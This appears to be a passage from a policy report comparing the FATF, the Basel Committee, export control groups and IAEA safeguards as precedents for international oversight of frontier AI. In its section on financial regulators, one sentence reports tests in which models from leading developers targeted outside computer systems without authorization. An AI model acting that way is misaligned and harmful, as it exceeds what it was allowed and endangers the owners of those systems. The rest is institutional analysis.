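After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF restricted Russia's membership in stages. That June, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*, the FATF barred Russia from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership. Russia therefore had no say in membership decisions when the FATF suspended it in February 2023. Russia presumably objected to the earlier restrictions, which is another sign that one member's opposition doesn't always block a decision.

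But the FATF has not put Russia on either list since the invasion. Ukraine pressed for a blacklisting, which the October 2024 plenary discussed but did not adopt, according to O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*. Suspension reduces Russia's status and influence, but Russia's financial intelligence agency points out that the suspension does not restrict Russian banks. Report.az noted in *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024) that Russia has also stayed active in the Eurasian regional body and held its presidency in 2024. Russia was still suspended in June 2026, according to the FATF's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026*.

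In 2025 the European Commission added Russia to its own list of high-risk countries without waiting for consensus. A government or regional authority with its own legal powers can go further than the informal body, at least for the banks it regulates.

The FATF is more independent than its formal rules suggest, but it is least independent when a finding would hurt a major power. That is a bad sign for AI oversight, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

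### Charities and poorer countries

Banks can respond to strict rules by dropping any customer who looks risky, a practice known as de-risking. Charities that work in war zones and small banks in poor countries are obvious candidates. Tighter FATF standards, together with new bank capital rules, made it harder for exporters in developing countries to get trade finance. This harm comes from the rules in general, so it can occur even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that the lists have little effect. Some governments have also used the FATF's recommendation on charities to justify restricting groups they dislike.

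The FATF reviewed these unintended consequences in 2021 and narrowed its recommendation on charities in 2023. In June 2026 it changed its rules on sanctions so that they don't block humanitarian aid. In its statements on the gray list, it now asks countries to protect aid, legitimate charities and remittances (the money that migrants send home). A bank has little reason to act on this, because its supervisor may fine it for handling dirty money but probably not for turning away an aid group.

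Poorer countries have gained slightly more of a voice. Jamaica and Nigeria now attend plenaries as guests representing their own countries, and since June 2026 the heads of the regional bodies have met in a new strategy group. That group is purely consultative, and the plenary's members still make the decisions.

### What the penalty depends on

Almost every country needs to move money through banks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Governments there support the FATF's standards and can give orders to those banks, so countries fear being listed. The FATF itself neither creates this dependence on the banks nor has authority over them. If the United States and the European Union told their banks to disregard the lists, the FATF could keep publishing them, but few finance ministers would worry about them.

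The threat works best on places that are well connected to the financial system and too weak to defy it, such as Monaco. It has much less effect on countries that are already largely cut off, such as Iran and North Korea, which face the heaviest penalties and have some of the worst records. The FATF reported in October 2026 that Iran had still not addressed most of its 2016 action plan. Iran has ratified two conventions that the FATF wanted it to join, but with reservations so broad that the FATF refused to lift the countermeasures.

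To copy the FATF, an AI body would need control over something developers find equally hard to do without, such as advanced chips or access to large markets. The governments that control these would also have to be willing to withhold them, even from companies they would rather protect.

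## The G20, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee

After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders set out to rewrite the rules for the world's banks without founding a new treaty organization. They agreed on goals and asked existing agencies to do most of the work. This is the closest precedent for leaders orchestrating AI oversight, and much of it succeeded, because standards with no legal force became law in most large economies. But by September 2026, fewer than half the members of the committee that wrote the bank rules had fully implemented the last part, nearly four years after its deadline. The United States was about to adopt a version that would lower requirements for its banks.

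### From the G20 to the banks

The G20 has no charter or money of its own and takes no votes. Viola (2015) argues in *Orchestration by design* that it governs finance largely by enlisting other bodies. The first leaders' summit, in Washington in November 2008, produced 47 goals. The G20 then "called upon" a range of agencies to pursue them and report back.

| Body | Its part | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
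| G20 | Sets goals and deadlines | None |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Coordinates the bodies that write standards and monitors whether countries follow them | A legal entity, but no treaty |
| Basel Committee | Writes standards for banks and grades national rules | No treaty |
| IMF and World Bank | Assess countries' economies and financial systems | Treaties |
| National and EU authorities | Turn standards into law and enforce them | National or EU law |

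The agencies are free to refuse. When the G20 asked the IMF to check whether its members' economic policies were compatible, the IMF described this as a request it "may choose to accept or decline". It accepted, and in 2011 its staff reported on imbalances in seven countries. A refusal was never very likely, since G20 governments hold much of the power on the IMF's board, and their central banks and supervisors sit on the Basel Committee. An orchestrator whose members help run the intermediaries should have little trouble finding willing ones, but those intermediaries are unlikely to be much more independent than the governments behind them.

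The G20 also strengthened weak intermediaries. The FSB's predecessor, founded in 1999, had a small staff and a weak structure. In 2009 the G20 replaced it with the FSB, which had more members and a stronger mandate, and in 2011 it agreed to make the FSB a permanent legal entity. At the 2009 London summit, G20 leaders also promised the IMF $250 billion in financing, with another $250 billion to follow. An orchestrator can therefore sometimes make its intermediaries more capable, provided its members are willing to pay for it.

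Orchestration worked less well for accounting. In 2009 the G20 asked the private boards that write the international and American accounting standards to agree on a single set by June 2011. Neither board answered to the G20, but both took its request seriously and sent it progress reports. G20 leaders repeatedly extended the deadline, and the United States still has its own standards.

Viola argues that governments chose such a weak instrument in such a severe crisis because they all wanted some regulation but disagreed about how much. Financial power was concentrated in a few countries, especially the United States and Britain, whose banks and markets had a lot to lose from strict global rules. Some economists had proposed a World Financial Organization with authority over its members, modeled on the World Trade Organization. Working through the G20 let governments avoid that. Viola also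 thinks it may have prevented more radical reform by giving countries outside the G7 a seat in a forum that couldn't implement anything directly.

This is a reasonable worry, and it resembles the whitewashing that orchestration theorists warn about. Still, banks did end up with new legal duties.

### How a standard becomes a duty

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, which together hold 90% of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Its best-known standards deal with capital, which is roughly the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. They set a minimum for this ratio:

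capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighting means that a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, so its capital ratio is 8%. If a legislature cuts the risk weight on half of those loans to zero, the ratio doubles to 16%, although the bank is no safer. A country can therefore greatly weaken the standard without changing the minimum ratio.

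The Committee agreed on the core of the current standards, known as Basel III, in 2010, but the agreement did not legally bind any bank. The European Union passed a regulation in 2013 that has applied directly to banks in every member country since January 2014. A later EU law, published by the Council of the EU (2019), describes the 2013 reform as "largely based on" the Basel standards. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies write the standards into their own binding rules after public comment. Once either process is complete, a bank that falls below the minimum is breaking domestic law, and its supervisor can order it to raise capital or, as a last resort, revoke its license.

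However, legislators can change the standards they copy. The EU gave banks more scope to assign government debt a risk weight of zero, and it reduced the weights on loans to small businesses. It also exempted some derivatives from the "CVA charge", extra capital to cover a bank's losses when the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy. These changes made it cheaper for banks to finance governments and companies, which European politicians wanted at the time.

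### Grading the members

The Committee assesses its members' rules for such changes and publishes the results. A team of foreign officials compares a jurisdiction's rules with the standard and grades each component as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. It then assigns an overall grade.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall. It found eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. The EU's rules on banks' own credit-risk models were materially non-compliant, and its rules on derivatives were non-compliant because of the CVA exemption. A Canadian official led the assessment team, which included experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States.

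The United States was graded "largely compliant" on the same day. The Committee had found the other seven jurisdictions it had assessed fully compliant, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014). The two largest powers it had assessed therefore received the lowest grades. Nine EU countries were members of the Committee, and they did not stop it from publishing. That is a better record of independence than the FATF has with its most powerful members, although the Committee may find candor easier because a bad grade carries no formal penalty.

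The EU did have some influence on the result. A preliminary assessment in 2012 rated its definition of capital materially non-compliant, but the final report raised this to largely compliant. In Bruegel's reading, European negotiators persuaded the assessment team, perhaps rightly, that the departures mattered less than it had first thought.

The assessors also had limited access. They met with selected banks but relied on data from European authorities, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, calculated how much each deviation affected banks' capital ratios. The party under review therefore controlled much of the evidence, so this wasn't full verification. This control matters less for banking law, which anyone can read, than it would for an unreleased AI model. The assessments also cover only the content of the rules, not how strictly supervisors enforce them or whether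 any particular bank has enough capital.

### What a bad grade changed

The European authorities praised the assessors' work but said it was hard to justify changing the law on the CVA charge while the Committee was revising that part of the standard. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were much angrier. They called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy" and insisted that it could not alter democratic decisions, although it had never claimed that power.

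The Committee asks members to report what they have done about its findings. The Basel Committee (2017) published such reports from the EU and 13 other jurisdictions, but noted that it had not reviewed or evaluated the actions in them. The EU kept an exemption from the CVA charge. In November 2025, nearly 11 years after the adverse grade, the EBA was still reviewing how national supervisors deal with the risk from the exempted derivatives, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow up peer review report* (2025). The EBA concluded that the supervisors in its sample mostly assess that risk well enough, which may be true but is the EU's own judgment of how well it manages a departure from the global standard.

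Bruegel quotes a senior policymaker's view that "compliance is influence", meaning that members that apply the standards faithfully have more say in the next ones. This gives officials who attend the meetings a real incentive to comply, but it probably matters little to a parliament that wants cheaper loans for local businesses.

The grades have had more effect elsewhere. The Committee reports that many jurisdictions amended their rules in response to its assessments, and those changes legally bind their banks. Publishing the grades may work best when the deviation is technical and few people at home care about it.

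### The last part of Basel III

Basel III also shows how well a soft standard survives changes of government. The Committee finished its last part between 2017 and 2019. Many banks calculate risk weights with their own models, which lets them make their assets look safer than they are. The new rules include an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

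The original deadline was January 2022. The Committee moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic, with five more years to phase in some elements. The Basel Committee (2026) has published the position on 30 September 2026:

| Element | Members where it is in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and output floor | around 85% |
| CVA charge | nearly 70% |
| Market risk (losses on trading) | more than 40% |
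| The whole package | 47% |

Three quarters of the members had at least published final rules for the whole package, and nearly all had announced that their banks must apply them by April 2027.

The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the market risk rules twice, to January 2027. The Bank of England also moved its main start date to January 2027. Both were waiting to see what the United States would do, because they did not want their banks to face tougher rules than their American competitors.

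American regulators have gone from proposing higher bank capital requirements to proposing lower ones. Under the Biden administration, they proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9% for the largest ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, under President Trump, the three agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new ones, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes. The new plan would cut requirements by about 5%, according to a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). These percentages cover different groups of banks, so they aren't strictly comparable.

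The proposals would also let a bank do up to $5 billion of trading, rather than $1 billion, before the market risk rules apply. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

A cut in requirements doesn't necessarily breach the Basel standards, because American rules were already stricter than the minimum in some respects. The Committee is scheduled to report on the American risk-weighting rules in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the deadline and after the current presidential term ends. Until then, the other members can complain or loosen their own rules.

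The delays in London and Brussels suggest that many governments will prefer to loosen their rules. Capital rules cost banks money, so each government is more willing to impose them when its competitors do the same. That helps the standard spread while the largest members support it, but makes other governments less willing to apply it when one of those members holds back. Governments would face similar pressure over frontier AI, where each fears that strict rules would slow its own developers and help another country's.

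But the Basel framework has survived several changes of government in its leading members, although how strictly it regulates banks depends on who is in office. Most members have put most of the package into law, even though the United States had not. An American administration that opposes new international bodies for AI is still completing a rule that it calls Basel III.

### What financial bodies monitor about AI

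Financial regulators already follow frontier AI closely. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about cyber risk from frontier AI and a possible disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He ranked the cyber risk as the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

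Bailey argued that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks, according to Stanciuc's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026). He asked banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once or hit a system they all share. His letter followed several tests in which models from leading developers targeted outside computer systems without authorization. Bailey also warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026).

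The FSB had already started work on how financial firms themselves use AI. In June 2026 it asked for comments on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. When Bailey wrote to the ministers again in October, he still highlighted AI as a risk, along with private credit and volatile government bond markets, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

None of this gives the FSB or the Basel Committee power over AI developers. Their standards bind banks because a bank needs a license, and the supervisor who grants it can examine the bank's books and give it orders. AI developers need no banking license. A supervisor can tell banks to test an AI product before they use it, or to stop buying it. The EU and Britain have also given financial regulators some powers over technology companies that banks rely on heavily. But those powers cover the services that financial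 firms buy and don't let a regulator inspect a training run or a model that a developer uses only internally.

They also miss much of the danger that Bailey described. A criminal can use an AI model to attack a bank even if neither the criminal nor the company that built the model does business with that bank. To bind developers as the Basel standards bind banks, a country would first need a law requiring developers, like banks, to hold a license.

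## Export control groups and the consensus rule

Since the 1970s, governments have used informal groups to limit the spread of weapons technology. Dozens of countries have adopted the groups' lists of sensitive goods as law, which makes the groups a useful security precedent for informal AI oversight. But any member can block a change to the lists, and Russia has blocked several major additions since 2022. Other governments have responded by adding the blocked controls to their own laws, which has worked fairly well, though it took the EU more than three years. The groups deal only with exports, however, and none can inspect what happens inside a member country, where developers train and test frontier models.

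### From a list to a license

| Group | Founded | What it covers | Who handles administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | Japan, as point of contact |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | France, as point of contact |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and "dual-use" goods | A small secretariat in Vienna |

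Dual-use goods are civilian products, such as lasers or computer chips, that also have military uses. The Australia Group, an export control group, covers chemical and biological weapons.

These groups all work in roughly the same way. Technical experts from the member governments negotiate a list that describes each item precisely enough for a customs officer to recognize it. The members adopt changes by consensus, usually at a yearly meeting, and each government then writes the list into its own licensing law. A company that wants to export a listed item has to apply for a license. Each government makes its own licensing decisions and can refuse if it distrusts the buyer. EU countries authorized €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the goods they sold outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control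 of exports* (2026).

A buyer who is refused in one country could try another, so members send each other notices of the exports they have refused. In the nuclear and missile groups, a government that receives a notice should consult the sender before it approves essentially the same sale. Wassenaar's rule is weaker, because a member can approve the sale and report it afterwards. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many sales they have prevented.

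The lists are soft law, but they rest partly on a legal duty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to regulate trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. The groups work out the details, and many countries outside them use the same lists. Frontier AI has no equivalent of that resolution, so an informal AI group would have to rely more on its members' willingness to legislate.

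### India's exclusion and the 2008 waiver

For 16 years a rule with no legal force shut India out of most of the world's nuclear trade. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, breaking its promises to Canada and the United States to use their exports peacefully, and the main suppliers founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response. In 1992 the group adopted a stricter rule. Members would sell most nuclear goods to a country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as a nuclear power only if that country opened all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. India would not open its weapons sites, so the rule effectively barred it from global nuclear commerce, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

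In 2005 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to a deal with the United States that would end this isolation, and he later risked the survival of his coalition to keep it. He would hardly have taken that risk if the rule had not harmed India. Still, the rule did not stop India from building nuclear weapons, and it tested more of them in 1998. The rule did not fully restrain suppliers either. Russia shipped reactor fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of nearly every other member, and the group had no way to punish Russia.

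The deal required an exemption from the 1992 rule, and the NSG's 45 members met in Vienna in September 2008 to decide on one. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted to ban sales of technologies that can produce material for bombs, and to end trade if India tested another weapon. India insisted on a "clean" exemption. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, lobbied governments by phone, and the meeting ran into a third day. Before that day's session began, President George W. Bush reportedly spoke with China's president, Hu Jintao. The Chinese delegation did not attend that day, and the German chair announced a consensus after three hours, according to the Pacific Forum (2019).

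Any of the six objectors could have stopped the waiver. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out the longest, then accepted slight changes to the text and a statement in which India repeated its existing promises. One diplomat told Reuters that many members had felt pressured by the Americans. Although the consensus rule gives New Zealand the same formal power as the United States, a small country that uses its veto may have to resist pressure from a much larger one alone.

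After the waiver, the consensus rule worked in India's favor. Several governments declared that they expected the waiver to lapse if India tested a weapon, but the text only provides for a meeting if a member thinks the circumstances require it. As the Arms Control Association notes, a single state could block a decision to cut off trade. American law, by contrast, requires American nuclear trade with India to stop after a test unless the president intervenes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* concluded that the waiver left nuclear trade with India almost entirely up to individual governments.

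A consensus rule therefore protects whatever happens when members fail to agree. One determined member could have kept the ban on trade in place by objecting to the waiver. Now that the waiver has been granted, one determined supplier can keep trade open by refusing to restore the ban.

If members of an AI body need consensus to publish a finding that a developer has broken the rules, the developer's home government can block it. Publishing the finding unless every member agrees to withhold it would remove that veto. The World Trade Organization made this change in 1995, and its members now adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But governments would first have to agree to such a default, and those with leading developers at home have the least reason to.

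### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which 17 countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. After the Cold War, CoCom's members wanted to help Russia gain access to the global high-technology market, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, which CoCom's controls had targeted, became a founding member of Wassenaar and so gained a veto over its controls.

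The consensus rule caused serious trouble after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI, Russia has since vetoed new list items in the nuclear, missile and Wassenaar groups, including several major Wassenaar proposals. Russia also obstructs new members. Montenegro has met all the conditions for joining Wassenaar but cannot get in, according to a Montenegrin government document described in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

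The group can still agree on some changes. At their December 2025 meeting, the 42 members updated the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer have military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Older controls also remain in place because removing an item, like adding one, requires consensus, so Russia cannot do it alone. But the list will gradually lose its value if governments can update it for paragliders but not for quantum computers. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would go out of date much faster.

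### Controls without consensus

The governments that wanted the new controls eventually adopted them anyway. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden were among those that wrote national lists covering emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These lists differed in wording, legal form and coverage, so exporters had several sets of rules to follow. EU law partly remedies this by letting one member country require licenses for goods on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

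In May 2024 EU ministers committed to finding a way to write into EU law the controls that Russia was blocking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The European Commission did this through its power to update the common EU list without a full new law, provided that the European Parliament and the member governments don't object within two months. It added items that EU countries had committed to control "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though Wassenaar had not adopted them, according to its memorandum (European Commission, 2025). The first EU-wide controls of this kind took effect on 15 November 2025. Britain scheduled similar ones for 16 December, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

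The EU did this again in September 2026, when the Commission announced controls on more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some of these controls came from decisions the groups made in 2025, and others from additional commitments by EU countries. They took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports that the United States and Japan have also built export controls on quantum technology that largely match those of the EU and Britain but remain legally separate.

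So Russia's veto delayed these controls but did not prevent them. According to SIPRI, governments used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before adopting them on their own. The group had lost much of its ability to make decisions, but its members still used it to work out common rules.

This only works if the countries that adopt a control make most of what it covers. The only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, is Dutch, so a Dutch license requirement has a large effect whether or not Russia agrees. For goods with many suppliers, a buyer can turn to a country that hasn't adopted the control. The parallel lists also have less legitimacy than agreed ones. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular rivals, or used as leverage in trade talks, make governments less willing to cooperate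 on any controls. It criticizes both China and the United States for this.

American and European officials have discussed excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR (2024). A group that decides everything by consensus has no obvious way to expel a member that objects. The FATF got around this problem by barring Russia from membership decisions in 2022 before suspending it, so the obstacle at Wassenaar may be partly a lack of will. SIPRI reports that proposals for alternative groups have gained little support.

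By 2026, the United States' absence was the more worrying one. In March 2025, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Wassenaar was due to hold its 30th-anniversary meeting in December 2026 with Russia still a member and the United States, its most powerful founder, less engaged.

A treaty would not necessarily have prevented the deadlock. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a November 2026 conference under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to start negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". That convention is a binding treaty, but its members also decide by consensus.

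### Cooperation with nothing to veto

The Proliferation Security Initiative, the American-led effort to stop weapons shipments, avoids the problem by making no collective decisions. It grew out of an embarrassment in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because they had no legal basis for seizing the cargo. Countries that join endorse non-binding principles. They share intelligence, practice boarding ships together and agree to use their own laws against suspicious cargo in their ports and waters or on ships that fly their flag. To get permission to board more quickly, the United States has also signed agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships.

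If American intelligence learns that a German-owned ship is carrying nuclear equipment, the United States can ask Germany for help, Germany can ask the owner to divert the ship, and officials in a friendly port can search it. The other members can't block this, because nobody has to ask them. But helping is voluntary, so a government that would rather not offend the buyer can let the ship pass.

In October 2003, the *BBC China* was diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya's secret nuclear program. American officials presented this as a triumph for the Proliferation Security Initiative. John Wolf, then in charge of nonproliferation at the State Department, later said the operation was separate from it. The countries involved already cooperated closely, so they might well have stopped the ship anyway.

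The initiative's membership had grown sevenfold by 2020, according to Vabulas and Snidal. But its achievements are hard to check, because governments keep most interceptions secret to protect their intelligence sources, and no central office publishes a count. Even a complete count of interceptions would not show how many shipments got through. An AI scheme that worked this way might help governments catch smuggled chips, but the public would mostly have to rely on governments' own accounts of its results.

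### What happens inside the border

Export controls give governments some influence over AI because its most important hardware comes from so few countries. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and officials can learn from license applications who is buying the chips and why. China belongs to the nuclear group but not to the missile group or Wassenaar, where its applications have stalled. Admitting China would bring a major technology supplier into the talks on common lists but would also give another country a veto.

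These export controls barely affect a developer that trains a model on chips in its own country. It needs no export license to train the model or let its staff use it. Customers abroad can use the finished model over the internet while its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, stay in a domestic data center. Export officials may therefore know a good deal about a foreign company's hardware but nothing about a dangerous model developed in their own country.

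The NSG has the same limitation and relies on a treaty body, the IAEA, to make up for it. The NSG's 2008 waiver lets members sell listed items to India only for civil nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). The suppliers control something India wants, and IAEA inspectors check what happens to it after delivery. Countries that export chips could similarly sell them only to data centers that accept outside inspection. They would first need inspectors who could tell what a data center was being used for, and export conditions would still give them no leverage over developers in their own countries.

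## Nuclear inspection and the AI treaties

Unlike informal bodies, the IAEA has a legal right to inspect, a permanent staff, and a board on which no country has a veto. It still missed Iraq's secret weapons program, and it could not stop North Korea from leaving. Since June 2025, Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. The nuclear treaties have been much better at exposing violations than at punishing them. Governments have written two treaties about AI, but neither creates an inspectorate.

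### How the inspectors keep count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons. It must also sign an agreement with the IAEA to declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA calls these checks "safeguards".

The country gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and then sends regular reports on the material there. The plant keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does, and about once a year it measures everything it has. Inspectors can then calculate how much is missing:

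unaccounted material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships out 300 kg and measures 397 kg at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off, because plutonium sticks to pipes and often comes in liquids and powders.

The IAEA's standard measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material with which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within about a year if the country would have to enrich it first.

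Accounts alone can't reliably detect the diversion of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) at the biggest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, ten times that amount. So inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis, put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras that keep recording after they leave. This is full verification because the operator does not control the equipment.

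If something looks wrong, the inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board decides most questions by simple majority. It can find a country in non-compliance, tell it to fix the problem and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can order all countries to impose sanctions, and each of the five recognized nuclear powers can veto such an order.

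### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and throughout the 1980s inspectors checked its declared nuclear material and found it all in place. The inspections worked as designed, but they could check only what Iraq chose to declare. Thousands of Iraqis were working on a weapons program in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site that the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors learned the scale of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere in the country.

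The IAEA's members responded by widening its powers. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a country declares its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Around 140 countries have brought it into force. But a country can decline to sign it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

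Inspectors caught North Korea's violation early. Soon after inspections began in 1992, their samples showed that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the program for some years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if the member judges that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

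Iran's case has gone on much longer. An opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, but the Board took three years to find Iran in non-compliance, and UN sanctions followed only in December 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal included an unusual "snapback" clause. If one of the parties complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore them. The World Trade Organization reverses the default in the same way for its rulings. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refuse to recognize them.

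The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding, so a consensus rule would have prevented it. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks.

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since then, Murphy (2026) reported that November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Their only recent inspections were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

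The IAEA therefore cannot establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and its latest estimate, 440.9 kg, is for 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

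IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied in November that holding Iran responsible blames the victim of the attacks, according to an Iranian state media report, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it also has a practical reason to worry about disclosing where its surviving uranium is, because its nuclear sites were attacked again in 2026. The IAEA cannot force a country to cooperate or protect it if it does. Its November report asked Iran only for "incremental steps" towards inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards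 inspections*.

### What the treaty added

The treaty system gave the IAEA a legal right to inspect, so a refusal is a violation that its Board can report. When North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993, other governments didn't need to prove that it was hiding a weapons program to object. Under an informal body, a country can usually decline a visit without violating any legal obligation.

The system also funds a permanent staff who compare each year's figures with the previous year's. North Korea's false declaration was discovered through laboratory work that a rotating group of diplomats could hardly have done. Because the Board votes by majority, neither the accused country nor its allies can veto a finding the way Russia has vetoed new items at the Wassenaar Arrangement.

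The system does not guarantee a penalty, and in all three cases the consequences depended on what the most powerful governments were willing to do. The FATF has arguably been quicker to punish, since it can add a country to its gray list about a year after a bad review. But these three cases are the worst ones, and most governments obey the IAEA's rules without any threat of punishment. Routine inspections also let rivals such as Brazil and Argentina be fairly sure that neither is building a bomb.

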